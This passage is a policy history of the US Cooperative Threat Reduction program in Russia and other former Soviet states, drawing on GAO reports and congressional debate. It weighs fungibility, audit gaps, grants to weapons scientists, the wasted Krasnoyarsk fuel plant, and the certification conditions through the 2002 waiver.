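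Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, found that technical cooperation in education and health displaced little, if any, of governments' own spending. Such aid often does not pass through the recipient's budget. It resembles CTR more closely, since CTR also supplied equipment and contractors, but scrapping missiles is very different from running schools and clinics.

None of this research can give a figure for Russia, but it does show that aid can free money for other uses, from almost none of the amount given to almost all of it. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1998) explains that when aid funds a project the government would have undertaken anyway, the government can spend its own money on something else. The CTR dispute therefore depends on what Russia would have done without help.

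### Whether Russia would have paid for the work

Hunter cited as evidence START I, which had committed Russia to weapons cuts whether or not the United States helped. Hoke acknowledged that the treaty did not say who would pay for destroying the weapons, but both men reasonably assumed that each country would pay for its own.

Solomon's evidence was stronger. He quoted an October 1994 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which did find that Russia could meet the treaty's limits without American aid. It found that Russia could also eliminate thousands of missiles, bombers and launchers over the next decade. GAO concluded that CTR officials had overstated their case when they told Congress that Russia needed the help.

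GAO gave several reasons. The Soviet Union and then Russia had been scrapping weapons under arms treaties for decades without American money. Russian officials said they had eliminated more than 400 launchers in the previous four years. Russia had already met all the limits that START I set for its third year and nearly half of those for its seventh. At that rate it would finish in five years, two years early. It still had to eliminate about 200 missiles and bombers and their launchers. The United States planned to send cranes, bulldozers, welding tools and plasma cutters, but CTR officials acknowledged that Russia already had similar equipment.

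American aid had contributed almost nothing to Russia's progress in eliminating strategic weapons. By June 1994 the United States planned to commit $130 million to that work but had paid out only about $60,000.

The Defense Department replied that the Soviet breakup had left equipment and skilled workers in other republics. It said the aid would help Russia destroy more weapons in the next two to three years, especially by removing bottlenecks at the shipyards that dismantled submarines. The department gave GAO a Russian schedule that included the aid but could not supply a schedule without it, so GAO could not tell how much time the aid would save. In later meetings, CTR officials conceded that Russia did not need the aid to meet START I and defended it as a way to speed up the work. GAO accepted that the aid could make the work more efficient and dropped a suggestion that Congress delay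 some of the money.

The critics were probably right that Russia would have done most of the work on START I launchers without the aid. But GAO based its conclusion on Russia's equipment and progress, much of it as reported by Russian officials, rather than on a study of Russia's budget. Solomon went further than GAO when he told the House that Russia had the money. Also, if the aid only brought the work forward, Russia saved money in the later years when it would otherwise have paid, not necessarily in the year the American equipment arrived.

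The finding also applied to only part of the program. The same GAO report lists $484 million of planned aid to Russia, and launchers and missiles account for 27 percent of it. The main kinds of work differed greatly in how likely Russia was to pay for them:

| Work in Russia | Planned aid in 1994 ($ million) | What Russia was doing | Likely saving to Russia |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Eliminating missiles, bombers and launchers | 130 | Had equipment and was making quick progress | Possibly most of the aid's value |
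| Storing fissile material | 140 | Had asked for help but had no construction budget | Probably small |
| Destroying chemical weapons | 55 | Lacked the technology and was likely to give the work low priority | Probably small |
| Securing and accounting for nuclear material | 30 | Had no consolidated national accounting system | Probably small |
| Protecting warheads in transit | 26.5 | Had already moved many warheads without American equipment | Probably small |

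The last column is a judgment based on GAO's evidence. By May 2003, the share for missiles, bombers and launchers had risen to about 39 percent of what the United States had spent in Russia. Some of that work went beyond START I, and CTR officials had argued that Russia would need help with the deeper cuts in START II.

Unlike the aid for launchers, the aid for securing nuclear material probably freed little Russian money. American officials told GAO that Russia's system for tracking the material was 20 years behind their own. The Defense Department planned to equip only two or three facilities as models and expected Russia to pay for the rest. But Russia could not always pay its weapons scientists, so it was unlikely to buy modern sensors and inventory systems for dozens of sites soon. It already paid guards, so the aid may have replaced some spending, but Russia probably would not have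 bought most of the new equipment itself.

The United States began delivering armored blankets for warheads only after Russia had finished bringing tactical warheads, those for short-range weapons, home from the other republics, so the blankets came too late to protect those shipments. Russia had been willing to move the warheads without the blankets, so receiving them saved it little or no money.

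Similarly, American officials expected Russia to give a low priority to paying to destroy the 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons it had declared. The Defense Department believed Russia would probably not have begun serious planning without American help.

The critics' case was even weaker outside Russia. GAO judged planned American aid crucial to eliminating missiles in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which lacked Russia's facilities and experience. The United States expected to pay more than 70 percent of the estimated cost in Ukraine. Solomon's amendment did not affect aid to either country, so he seems to have accepted that their situation differed from Russia's.

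The critics' one good answer to this evidence was that a low Russian budget does not prove that Russia would have spent little without aid, because a government that expects someone else to pay has a reason not to budget for the work. The Mayak store is the best example. In 1994 Russia's atomic energy ministry said that it was running out of room for material from dismantled warheads, but some American agencies thought that the defense ministry had enough space at its own sites. The new store would cost about $315 million, and the atomic energy ministry had no budget for it and had even failed to pay its own designers.

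Russia may not have been able to afford the storage facility, or it may have been waiting for the United States to pay for it. The Defense Department took the second possibility seriously enough to warn that it would drop the project if Russia did not budget for it. GAO also reported that some American supporters of the facility argued that Russia might blame the United States for delays in dismantling warheads if it did not help, an argument that gives Russia an incentive to wait.

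### What Russia was spending its money on

Critics argued that Russia then spent the money it saved on weapons. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, answered that the Russian military was not expanding. He told the House that Russia's defense budget had fallen 20 percent in the past year and was at 45 percent of its 1992 level. He also said it was less than a fifth of the Soviet budget at its 1988 peak, though that comparison is unfair because the Soviet budget covered a much larger country.

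Others with little sympathy for Moscow also saw the Russian military collapsing. *The Future of the Russian Military* (Kipp, Blank and Garnett 1996), a Heritage Foundation publication, described the armed forces' crisis as the deepest since the Russo-Japanese War and the First World War.

CTR aid was small compared with these changes. Solomon put the aid to Russia at $200 million a year. His figures for Chechnya and the submarines add up to $7 billion, though he did not say how many years that covered. If Russia's military budget was even $5 billion before the latest cut, a 20 percent fall removed $1 billion, five times the yearly aid. Only part of that aid replaced Russian spending.

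Hamilton's figures do not fully refute the charge, because a shrinking military can still build a few dangerous weapons, and extra money matters more to an army that has little. Gilman said that Russia was modernizing its weapons despite a shortage of funds. But a military that short of money would have been less likely to pay for scrapping old weapons itself, so the aid would have replaced less of its spending.

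The timing weakens the claim about Chechnya. Russian troops entered the region in December 1994. By June 1994 the United States had paid out only $46.5 million on projects in Russia, including $14 million for railcars, $11 million for designing the Mayak store and $9 million for emergency response equipment. Hoke put total spending by May 1996 at $500 million. Even if all of that money had gone to Russia and saved it a dollar for every dollar spent, it would have covered only a tenth of what Solomon said the war had cost.

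Any savings from the aid might not have gone to the army. Much of the aid for fissile material went to work run by the atomic energy ministry, and the defense ministry had no automatic claim on another ministry's savings. But the atomic energy ministry also made nuclear weapons, so it could have spent the savings on those. The finance ministry could also have moved the money elsewhere, such as to wages or pensions.

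Aid for defense conversion could reach the arms industry more directly. Under CTR, the United States planned to help four Russian arms enterprises set up civilian businesses. Three of the four parent companies were to remain state-owned, and they would go on making some military equipment. GAO warned that profits and technology from the new businesses could flow back to the parents unless the United States put safeguards in place. In 1994 these projects made up $40 million of the planned aid to Russia.

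#### The SS-27 missile

The example critics cited most often was the SS-27, a new version of Russia's SS-25 missile. Hunter said that it cost Russia "a ton of money," and nobody disputed that Russia was building it. The Clinton administration argued that the treaties allowed the missile and had encouraged Russia to build something like it. The SS-27 carried one warhead, while many older Russian missiles carried several. American negotiators had long wanted Russia to give up these multiple-warhead missiles because each could destroy several targets in a first strike. START II would require Russia to scrap so many of them that it would have to build new single-warhead missiles to keep the number of warheads it was permitted.

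Warhead counts support the administration's case. John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, told the House that Russia had eliminated 32 SS-18 missiles, which could carry a total of 320 warheads. Russia would have needed 320 SS-27s to replace those warheads. The counts do not settle the question, though, because Hunter also worried about accuracy, and a newer missile would stay in service longer.

Solomon also charged that Russia had not destroyed a single warhead and was going to put the old ones on new missiles. But according to the GAO report he had quoted, Russian officials told the United States that they were dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year and did not want American help. American inspectors had not verified any of this work, so Solomon could fairly say that it was unproven. But his charge did not show that the aid was fungible, because CTR was not paying to dismantle warheads.

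#### The Yamantau complex

Russia was also building a large underground complex at Yamantau Mountain, in the Urals. Hunter said it was bigger than the District of Columbia and feared that Russia could use it to keep making weapons after a nuclear attack. Solomon called it a command bunker. The Clinton administration thought the project made little sense during an economic crisis but did not consider it a threat at the time.

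The giant bunker complex at Yamantau supports the view that Russia's government had money and chose to spend it on other things, but it is poor evidence that American aid paid for the complex. A government that puts a bunker ahead of guarding plutonium may well do the same without aid, and leave the plutonium unguarded. The SS-27 missile raises the same problem. Critics cited Russia's military projects as proof that it could afford to disarm, but those projects also suggest that it did not want to spend money on disarming.

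The charge persisted after the 1996 debate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Purposes of Russian Aid* supported continuing the program but listed the use of American funds for Russia's nuclear modernization among its reported flaws. In 1998 the House National Security Committee said it was concerned that Russia might not eliminate weapons without American help, even though treaties required it to and it was spending money on new missiles. That concern weakens the fungibility argument, because if Russia would not have paid for the work itself, the aid would have freed little money for other uses. During his confirmation in January 2001, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld said that Russia should not ask for more dismantlement money while it was building new weapons. The American Spectator's *Cooperative Threat Reductio Ad Absurdum* later claimed that Russia rarely paid its agreed share and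 that the United States was paying to upgrade Russian military capabilities.

### How supporters answered

Many supporters replied that Russia never received any cash. Ronald Dellums of California, the senior Democrat on the House National Security Committee, said the money went to American firms that helped dismantle weapons.

Delivering aid in kind is a good answer to the fear that Russian officials would steal the money or spend it on the war, but only a partial answer to fungibility. If Russia would have bought a crane to cut up submarines, an American crane saves it the price, no matter who built the crane or signed the contract. If Russia already had a crane, as was often the case, the American one may free the Russian one for other work. In-kind delivery limits the money freed to what Russia would have spent on the task, so it matters most for projects that Russia had no plans to fund.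 It offered little protection for launchers that Russia was already destroying.

John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had helped fund the program from the start, had a better reply. If Russia had to use its own money, he said, "they just would not demilitarize their nuclear weapons." This challenges the critics' first premise, because if Murtha was right, Russia had planned to spend almost nothing on demilitarization and the aid freed almost no money.

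Murtha was probably right about much of the security work and about chemical weapons, but his claim was too broad. Russia was dismantling warheads without American help, and GAO had found that it could meet START I without aid. Other supporters weakened Murtha's case when they told the House that CTR had put Russia ahead of its START I schedule, because Russia would presumably have done that work later anyway.

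According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the aid used a more careful version of Murtha's argument against proposals to cut it off over Russian modernization. If Russia had to choose, they said, it would keep building new missiles and leave the old ones in place. This is plausible for weapons that no treaty in force required Russia to give up, but less so for those it had to eliminate under START I, because keeping them would have meant breaking the treaty, and Russia had shown no sign of wanting to do that.

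Dellums accepted that money is fungible but answered, "Big deal." He thought removing 3,800 warheads from deployment mattered far more than anything Russia might do with the savings. Supporters also compared the program with missile defense. Gene Taylor, a Mississippi Democrat, said the United States could not stop even one Russian missile in flight. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, the program cost less than $3 billion over seven years, which was less than the country spent in a single year on missile defense research and development.

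Dellums and Hyde both judged the program by whether it reduced the total threat to the United States, which was the right test, but they reached opposite conclusions. Dellums could not credit the aid with all 3,800 warheads, because that total covered the whole former Soviet Union and included warheads that Russia and the other republics would have withdrawn anyway. The benefit of the aid was the work that would not have happened without it, plus any gain in speed and safety.

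The critics' argument is also limited, because the aid could free Russian money only by paying for work Russia would have done anyway. If Russia would have done most of the work alone, the aid could free more money, but there was less reason to worry that stopping it would leave weapons in place. If Russia would have done little, the aid could free little, and the United States got more for its money. At most, $200 million of aid in a year could free $200 million, and only if Russia had already planned to do all the work.

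Aid for security at nuclear sites was clearly worth the risk of freeing money for the Russian military. Russia was spending little on modern controls, so the aid could free little money, and a single theft could give terrorists or a hostile government the material for a bomb. The benefits and risks of aid for destroying START I launchers were much more evenly balanced. Russia was already scrapping these weapons, so the aid made their destruction earlier and perhaps safer, but it may have saved Russia much of the cost.

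Near the end of the debate, Dellums told Solomon that if the Russians really were "bad guys," that was all the more reason to help dismantle their weapons. This argument is strong where Russia would otherwise have kept the weapons, but weak for launchers it was about to destroy anyway, because a hostile government would keep the savings and the United States would only get the launchers destroyed somewhat sooner.

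## Whether the money was accounted for and well spent

Other critics doubted that American aid did its job, which those debating freed money had assumed. They said that nobody could show where the money went, that some of it reached people still making weapons for Russia, and that some of it bought useless things.

### Tracing the money

At first, members of Congress complained that the program was spending too little. The Congressional Research Service reported that after three years the Defense Department had obligated $434 million of the first $1.2 billion and had spent only about a tenth of the total. One result was that $329 million in spending authority had lapsed by the end of 1994. In October 1994, GAO reported that officials had missed the deadline for transferring $212 million of the money authorized for 1992.

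Some of the delay began in Washington, where the first Bush administration thought the program premature and identified few projects until Congress grew impatient. Ukraine then took almost a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million, and the Russian parliament delayed the Moscow science center for almost two years. The United States had hoped to send surplus railcars to carry warheads, but they were so hard to adapt to Russian railways that engineers spent two years developing kits to improve Russian cars instead.

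Some members of Congress, seeing few results, suspected that the money was going to airplane tickets and hotel rooms for American delegations to Moscow. Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, cited Russian soldiers' travel to Kansas. Congress itself had added contacts between American and former Soviet officers to the program's purposes for fiscal year 1993, so such a trip could be a poor use of the money without diverting it from those purposes. By May 1995 the program had spent only $3.8 million on contacts with the Russian military, about 2 percent of its total spending.

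The spending figures also made the program look less active than it was, because the Defense Department paid contractors long after they did the work. GAO checked 18 projects in June 1995 and found that contractors had completed work worth $205.7 million by March, almost twice what the department had paid them.

More seriously, GAO's 1994 report found that the Defense Department had not yet carried out any audits of how recipients used U.S. aid, although the United States had the right to do so. Congress responded in the defense law for fiscal year 1995 by requiring the department to report by January 5, 1995, on where the aid was, what condition it was in and whether recipients were using it as intended.

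The department gave its report that date but did not send it until May 31. The report did not describe the condition of the equipment, and its list of deliveries stopped at February 2. According to GAO, which reviewed the report that September, the department delivered another $38 million of aid between February and May, nearly half the value of everything it had delivered by then. The list also left out the railcar kits, which the department cited elsewhere in the report as an example of how it accounted for aid.

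By July 1995 the department had carried out five audits in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, and the aid at those sites was accounted for and being used properly. Russia had delayed the first audit on its territory for ten months by questioning the procedures. When American inspectors arrived, they saw 8 modified railcars and 32 kits that had not yet been installed, and they checked the documents for all 115 kits.

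The department then told Congress that it was reasonably confident about the whole program, apart from one incident that it kept classified. GAO did not think the evidence supported this. The department had cited information on only 9 of the 23 projects with aid in use and had audited only 3 of those 9. Some of its tests were also weak. For example, inspectors could tell from worn spots, folds and rips whether Russia had used the armored blankets, but not whether it had used them only for warheads.

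In 1994, the critics were right that nobody could show where the aid had gone. A year later the department could show it for a few projects, and by June 2001 GAO considered the department's oversight adequate but still limited by the audit procedures, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005).

Inspectors found at least one diversion. Steensma (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*, told the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general that Russia had put the wrong chemical in some American containers meant for missile propellant, though nobody knew how many. The inspectors had no equipment for opening the containers safely, so they had compared serial numbers and noted the containers' external condition.

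### Grants to scientists who still worked on weapons

The science center in Moscow managed its money more carefully than most of the program did. It paid scientists directly every quarter so their institutes could not keep the grants, and it banned the use of its funds for weapons work. In its first year or so, it approved 130 projects involving 8,200 scientists and engineers. Its officials counted at least 1,000 of them as core weapons specialists.

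Program materials often called grant recipients "former" weapons scientists, but GAO found in June 1995 that many might not be. Recipients could keep their jobs at institutes that did weapons work, and some spent as little as 10 percent of their time on their grant projects. The center tracked only that time and could not say what they did with the rest. Its officials doubted that most were working on anything else, and said the scientists stayed at the institutes for social benefits that the center did not provide.

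GAO took this to mean that the center had failed to redirect the scientists to peaceful work. Other critics went further and said the United States was supporting Russian weapons programs. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' pay, not replace it. The center existed to stop scientists from selling their skills to other countries, and it could succeed even if they stayed at Russian weapons institutes.

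This answer is good but incomplete. A specialist who is still designing weapons has fresher knowledge to sell than one who left years ago, so excluding such people would have defeated the purpose. But a grant that keeps a hungry scientist in Russia also keeps that scientist available to the Russian weapons program. The ban on weapons work applied only to work done under the grant, not to the other 90 percent of a recipient's week. Still, a designer working for a country with no warheads seems clearly more dangerous than another one working for a country that already had thousands, so the trade seems to have been worth making.

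The Energy Department's version, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, was harder to defend. It began in 1994 and paid for research that was supposed to grow into commercial jobs. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), the program had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, but only $23.7 million (37 percent) had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's own laboratories, which ran and oversaw the projects. GAO could not find out how much reached the scientists, because the institutes first took out overhead, taxes and other fees. Program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying, and some of those scientists were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction.

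Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had asked for the investigation. According to the Acronym Institute (1999), a British disarmament group, he called it "absolutely unacceptable" to give taxpayers' money to people working on poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons. In *Subsidizing Russia’s nuclear scientists*, Waller stressed the waste and quoted GAO's finding that neither the department nor its laboratories required receipts from the Russian institutes.

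These complaints conflict. If the scientists should not have had the money, it was no loss that most of it stayed in American laboratories. Supporters of CTR had boasted that its money went mainly to American firms, but that does not justify the laboratories' share, because those firms were cutting up missiles, while the Energy Department's program was supposed to provide income to scientists. The cost of oversight does not justify it either, since nobody was collecting receipts.

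The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union* defended the program, describing its problems as "normal growing pains" and noting that it had funded more than 400 projects at about 170 institutes and organizations. GAO agreed that the program had employed weapons scientists, but it had not produced the lasting commercial jobs it promised. For fiscal year 2000, Congress cut the program's funding request from $30 million to $25 million and the request for the Nuclear Cities Initiative, a newer program for Russia's closed nuclear cities, from $30 million to $7.5 million.

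The Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million by December 2000, about 70 percent of it in the United States, according to GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. About half of its projects, such as deliveries of medical equipment and school exchanges, were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists. Russian officials said that most of the scientists the program paid still worked on weapons and drew a government salary.

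In 2007 GAO concluded that the Energy Department had overstated the achievements of its older program. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental organization, reported that more than half of the 6,450 scientists in a sample of projects had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group had received about $10 million, or 40 percent of what those projects paid their staff. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money had helped them attract and keep younger scientists. That use of the money is hard to justify as a way of keeping Soviet weapons knowledge from spreading.

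These figures do not measure how many scientists would have sold their skills without the grants. GAO told Congress in 2000 that this might never be known. State Department officials had said in 1995 that the scientists they were worried about seemed to be staying in Russia, but that it was difficult to tell how much of this was due to the center.

### The plant with no fuel to destroy

The clearest case of waste was a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, for destroying a toxic rocket fuel called heptyl. Russia had to drain the fuel from the missiles it was scrapping, and it told the United States that its storage tanks were full. In April 1995 the Defense Department hired an American company, Thiokol, to build a plant that would turn 30,000 metric tons of heptyl into industrial solvent. The plant was ready for testing in January 2002, but the Americans then learned that Russia had used nearly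 all the fuel to launch rockets into space.

The plant had cost nearly $95 million. In February 2003 the Defense Department approved a plan to take it apart and salvage what it could.

The project's yearly plans never listed other uses of the fuel as a risk, although the Americans had had plenty of warning. In December 1992 Russian officials said they planned to use some of the missile fuel for space launches, though they estimated only 3,000 tons. The following September the United States signed an agreement letting Russia into the commercial launch business. From January 1995 to June 2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fueled rockets, which burned an estimated 12,500 tons, and Steensma thought engine tests could have used even more.

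The agreement with Russia was also weak. It did not oblige Russia to supply any heptyl, gave the United States no remedy if it didn't, and did not allow Americans to inspect the military's storage tanks. Russia's space agency later said that the situation had been changing too fast for the agency to keep Washington properly informed.

GAO wrote that Russia had "diverted" the heptyl, but the fuel was Russia's own, so no American aid was diverted. The United States lost its money, but the security loss was small because the fuel was gone whether a chemical plant or a rocket engine consumed it.

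A second project failed a year later. The Defense Department spent almost $100 million designing a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors, first at Perm and then at Votkinsk, where residents protested that it would harm the environment. Russian officials promised the land would be available by September 2002, but in January 2003 they reported that the regional government had refused the permit. The Americans had not listed the land as a risk until April 2002, and they had signed a single contract for the whole job instead of paying for it in stages.

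Together the two failures cost nearly $200 million, or about 7 percent of what CTR had spent by May 2003. Duncan Hunter, who by then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the department should have known that the Krasnoyarsk plant would stand idle. He added a requirement to the fiscal year 2004 defense law that American managers work on site at CTR projects to make sure the projects met their objectives.

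On-site managers would probably have helped less at Krasnoyarsk than Hunter supposed. A manager at the plant could have monitored construction but not the fuel levels in Russian military fuel tanks hundreds of miles away. The United States needed a right to check the tanks and a Russian promise to deliver the fuel.

The Defense Department's own reforms dealt more directly with these gaps. In July 2003 it filled key posts, vacant since 1998, in the office that should have supervised the projects. It divided projects into three phases and required approval before more money went into the next phase. It also began meeting Russian officials twice a year to review each side's commitments. In 2005 GAO considered these changes a real improvement, but noted that the department had finished 77 projects without formally reviewing any of them to see what had worked.

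### The charge that no warhead had been dismantled

Some critics questioned the usefulness of the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program because it had not produced the verified dismantlement of a single nuclear warhead. The Clinton administration answered that CTR "never set out to dismantle warheads directly." Its job was to help move, store and safeguard weapons, and to destroy the missiles, bombers and silos that could deliver them.

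The administration had little choice, because Russia did not want American help with its warheads, although it did accept about $5 million worth of machine tools for the work from France. Still, the administration's answer was slightly too simple. The 1991 act listed the destruction of nuclear weapons among the program's purposes, and a member of Congress who had voted for it could reasonably have expected that to include warheads.

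The charge is a fair caution about interpreting the program's totals. A "deactivated" warhead is no longer on a working missile, but it may be stored in a bunker, and Russia could in principle use it again. Still, removing the warhead and destroying the missile makes the warhead much harder to use quickly, so the lack of verified dismantlement does not show that the program achieved nothing.

### What the aid had changed by 1995

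GAO concluded in its June 1995 report that the "material impact" of American equipment and services had so far been limited. Several large projects had barely begun, and Russia had moved ahead of its START I schedule before much aid arrived.

The Defense Department objected that about 630 launchers and bombers had been eliminated across the former Soviet Union since 1991. GAO replied that Russia had eliminated more than 400 of them by July 1994, before CTR delivered any equipment for the purpose. The department also said that Russia was "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but Russia had not yet cut anything up with them. When GAO asked how many weapons the aid had helped destroy, officials said it might be impossible to work out.

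Ukraine was the main exception. American cranes, vehicles, fuel, tires and batteries helped it remove warheads from missiles and send them to Russia. By April 1995 it had sent about 700 warheads, or 40 percent of the total. Ukrainian officials told GAO that the work could not continue without the aid. They had an interest in saying so, but GAO had reached much the same view the year before.

The Clinton administration's main defense was that GAO had measured the wrong thing. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all begun to worry about the cost of giving up their nuclear weapons and to question their 1992 promise to do so. After the United States promised to help pay, each approved START I, joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and later returned its warheads. The Arms Control Association called the aid "a key incentive" for their decisions. Critics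 answered that the United States had spent too little by then to produce such a result.

All the nuclear warheads had left Kazakhstan by April 1995, when the United States had spent only about $1 million there on projects of every kind. Such low spending rules out American-supplied equipment as the explanation for their removal. But it is a poor objection to the claim that American aid influenced the decision to give them up, because a promise of aid can change a government's mind before any money arrives.

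It is harder to show that the promise was decisive. GAO did not dispute that the program had political effects, but it had not set out to measure them. The order of events and the three governments' complaints about cost fit the administration's account. But if Jack Matlock's 1991 testimony was right, Belarus and Kazakhstan had little wish to keep their weapons and might have given them up anyway. The case is strongest for Ukraine, which had the most to dismantle, could not do it alone, and received both the promise and useful equipment.

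## The certification conditions and the power to waive them

Audits and project reviews governed how the Defense Department spent the money, and Congress also set conditions on the recipients' conduct. A member who distrusted Russia could therefore vote for CTR and still insist that the President certify Russia's conduct before spending anything there. For sixteen years, the two sides of the CTR debate in Washington fought over whether a President could honestly make that certification and what should happen if he could not.

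### What the six conditions demanded

The conditions appear in the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) under the heading "Exclusions." The President had to certify to Congress that a recipient was "committed to" each of six things:

| Commitment | What it demanded | What the law left open |
|---|---|---|
| Investing substantially in destroying its own weapons | The recipient had to pay part of the cost | How much was "substantial" |
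| Forgoing military modernization beyond legitimate defense needs, and not replacing destroyed weapons of mass destruction | Disarmament could not make room for a new arsenal | Which needs were legitimate |
| Keeping parts and fissile material from destroyed warheads out of new ones | Old plutonium and uranium had to stay out of the arsenal | How anyone would check |
| Helping the United States verify the destruction it paid for | Americans had to be able to confirm the results | How much access was enough |
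| Complying with all relevant arms control agreements | The recipient had to keep its treaties | Which treaties counted, and how serious a breach had to be |
| Observing internationally recognized human rights, including protection of minorities | The government had to treat its own people decently | How much abuse was disqualifying |

The verification condition covered only weapons destroyed under the American program, so Russia could keep Americans away from the warheads it was dismantling on its own without violating the condition.

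Congress soon revised the terms. A 1992 law, found in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate demilitarization*, required a new certification every year and limited the investment condition to countries that had agreed, in a treaty or otherwise, to destroy such weapons. Congress kept that limit when it rewrote the conditions in 1993.

In 1991 the conditions applied only to help with destroying weapons. According to the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2007), the 1993 version prohibited all assistance to a country without a certification. This change drew less notice but mattered more later. A dispute about germ weapons, for example, could now stop the United States from putting up a fence around a warhead storage site.

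### How the Clinton administration certified Russia

A government can be committed to a treaty while violating it. The Congressional Research Service observes that "committed to" can be a less demanding standard than one that requires precise behavior, and that Congress expected the President to use judgment. The Clinton administration certified Russia every year. *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002) reports that Elisa Harris, who handled nonproliferation on Clinton's National Security Council staff, later explained that all the relevant agencies had judged President Yeltsin and his government committed to their obligations.

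The case for certifying Russia was weakest on chemical and biological weapons. The administration acknowledged doubts about whether Russia was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and with U.S.-Russian agreements to destroy chemical weapons and exchange data about them. It certified Russia anyway, citing the extensive steps Russia had taken under START I and other treaties. It also cited Yeltsin's promises, some of them private, to resolve the remaining questions.

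Critics objected that the administration relied on what Russian leaders said rather than on what Russia did. They had the better reading of the law, which referred to "all relevant" agreements, so a good record on missiles could not make up for a doubtful one on anthrax. But the law gave the President no way to report the doubts while continuing the program. If he refused to certify Russia, the aid stopped, so officials who wanted it to continue had a strong reason to take Yeltsin at his word.

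The administration had two pieces of evidence on the reuse of fissile material. Russia had agreed to sell the United States 500 metric tons of uranium from nuclear weapons, and it had asked for help in building the Mayak store for plutonium. Russian officials said their country had not needed such a store when it was putting old material into new warheads.

The Congressional Research Service also gives the critics' answer that the 500 tons were a small part of the highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union had produced, and that the United States could not see what Russia was doing with the rest. The United States also did not know how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made, so it could not tell whether plutonium at Mayak would come from scrapped warheads or from old stocks. The President could reasonably guess from the sale and the store that the condition was met, since Russia was cutting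 its arsenal and had less use for old material, but the law called for him to certify it.

The dispute over modernization was mainly about the SS-27 missile. The administration held that the missile did not exceed legitimate defense needs because the treaties allowed it. Critics thought that the SS-27 and the Yamantau complex plainly exceeded those needs, and that a government with money for both was also breaking the investment condition.

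The law set no standard for either judgment, so neither side could prove its case on either point. The ban on replacing destroyed weapons was more awkward for the administration because it made no exception for replacements that a treaty allowed. A member of Congress who read the ban literally could conclude that Russia stopped qualifying when it built the SS-27.

Some members of Congress wanted to delete the words "committed to" from the certification requirement, so that the President would have to certify actual compliance. Others wanted to require Russia to end all nuclear modernization, legitimate or not. Supporters of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) replied that the United States and Russia regularly questioned each other's compliance, usually over matters too minor to justify stopping the work. Congress kept the looser wording for the program as a whole, and a list of ten conditions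 that House critics proposed in 1996 never became law.

The Clinton administration did withdraw one certification, declining to certify Belarus for fiscal year 1998 because of a pattern of human rights abuses. The United States had little to lose there, because Belarus had already given up its warheads and had only a small share of the program. Russia, where the United States had more to lose, had kept its certification throughout its first war in Chechnya, although its army's treatment of civilians was at least as hard to reconcile with the human rights condition.

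### The stoppage of 2002

President George W. Bush's administration looked at much the same information about Russia as Clinton's had and reached the opposite conclusion. The Clinton administration had sent its last certification to Congress on January 20, 2001, Clinton's final day in office, and the new administration had a year to issue its own. In its first review, early in 2002, the Bush administration found "serious concerns" about Russian chemical and biological activities.

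A State Department official gave Bleek some of the reasons. Russia allowed Americans little access to its military biological facilities, and veterans of the Soviet germ weapons program still held important defense posts. American officials also doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons and wanted a better plan for destroying them. Bellona reported another grievance, that the Kremlin would not share information about certain genetically engineered strains of anthrax.

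After the deadline passed on January 20, 2002, the law barred the Defense Department from committing money to new work in Russia. According to Bellona, the President could waive the conditions on several similar programs for national security reasons, but not those on CTR.

In mid-March the administration told key members of Congress that it would not certify Russia. On March 21 it asked for authority to waive the conditions, as part of an emergency spending request. It informed Moscow in early April. On April 9 Alexander Yakovenko, a spokesman for the Russian Foreign Ministry, replied that Russia had kept both treaties and that Washington had produced no "concrete facts" to the contrary. He said the Americans should raise any questions through the consultations already set up for that purpose.

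Agencies could still spend money they had already obligated, so the stoppage spread gradually as contracts ran out. The Carnegie Endowment (2002), a research institution in Washington, listed new contracts that the freeze would block, including those to secure warheads, dismantle submarines and long-range missiles, and create jobs for former chemical and biological weapons scientists. The State Department's science center and its border security programs also could not start new projects.

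The Energy Department's programs had no comparable condition, so it could still install new alarms to protect plutonium, while the Defense Department could not do the same for finished warheads. The freeze depended on the wording of budget laws and had little to do with where the danger was.

Richard Lugar told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on April 23 that the halt to new projects was "a dangerous situation" and urged Congress to grant the waiver quickly. Jesse Helms disagreed, and had written to Secretary of State Colin Powell on April 18 that it made no sense to help Russia meet its obligations if Moscow was using "freed-up Russian funds" for illegal weapons programs. His letter combined the older argument about fungibility with the new one about compliance.

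Congress approved a temporary waiver on July 24. According to *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding* (Boyd, 2002), Bush signed the law on August 2 and the waiver on August 7, releasing more than $300 million. But the waiver authority expired with the fiscal year on September 30, so officials had less than eight weeks to use it.

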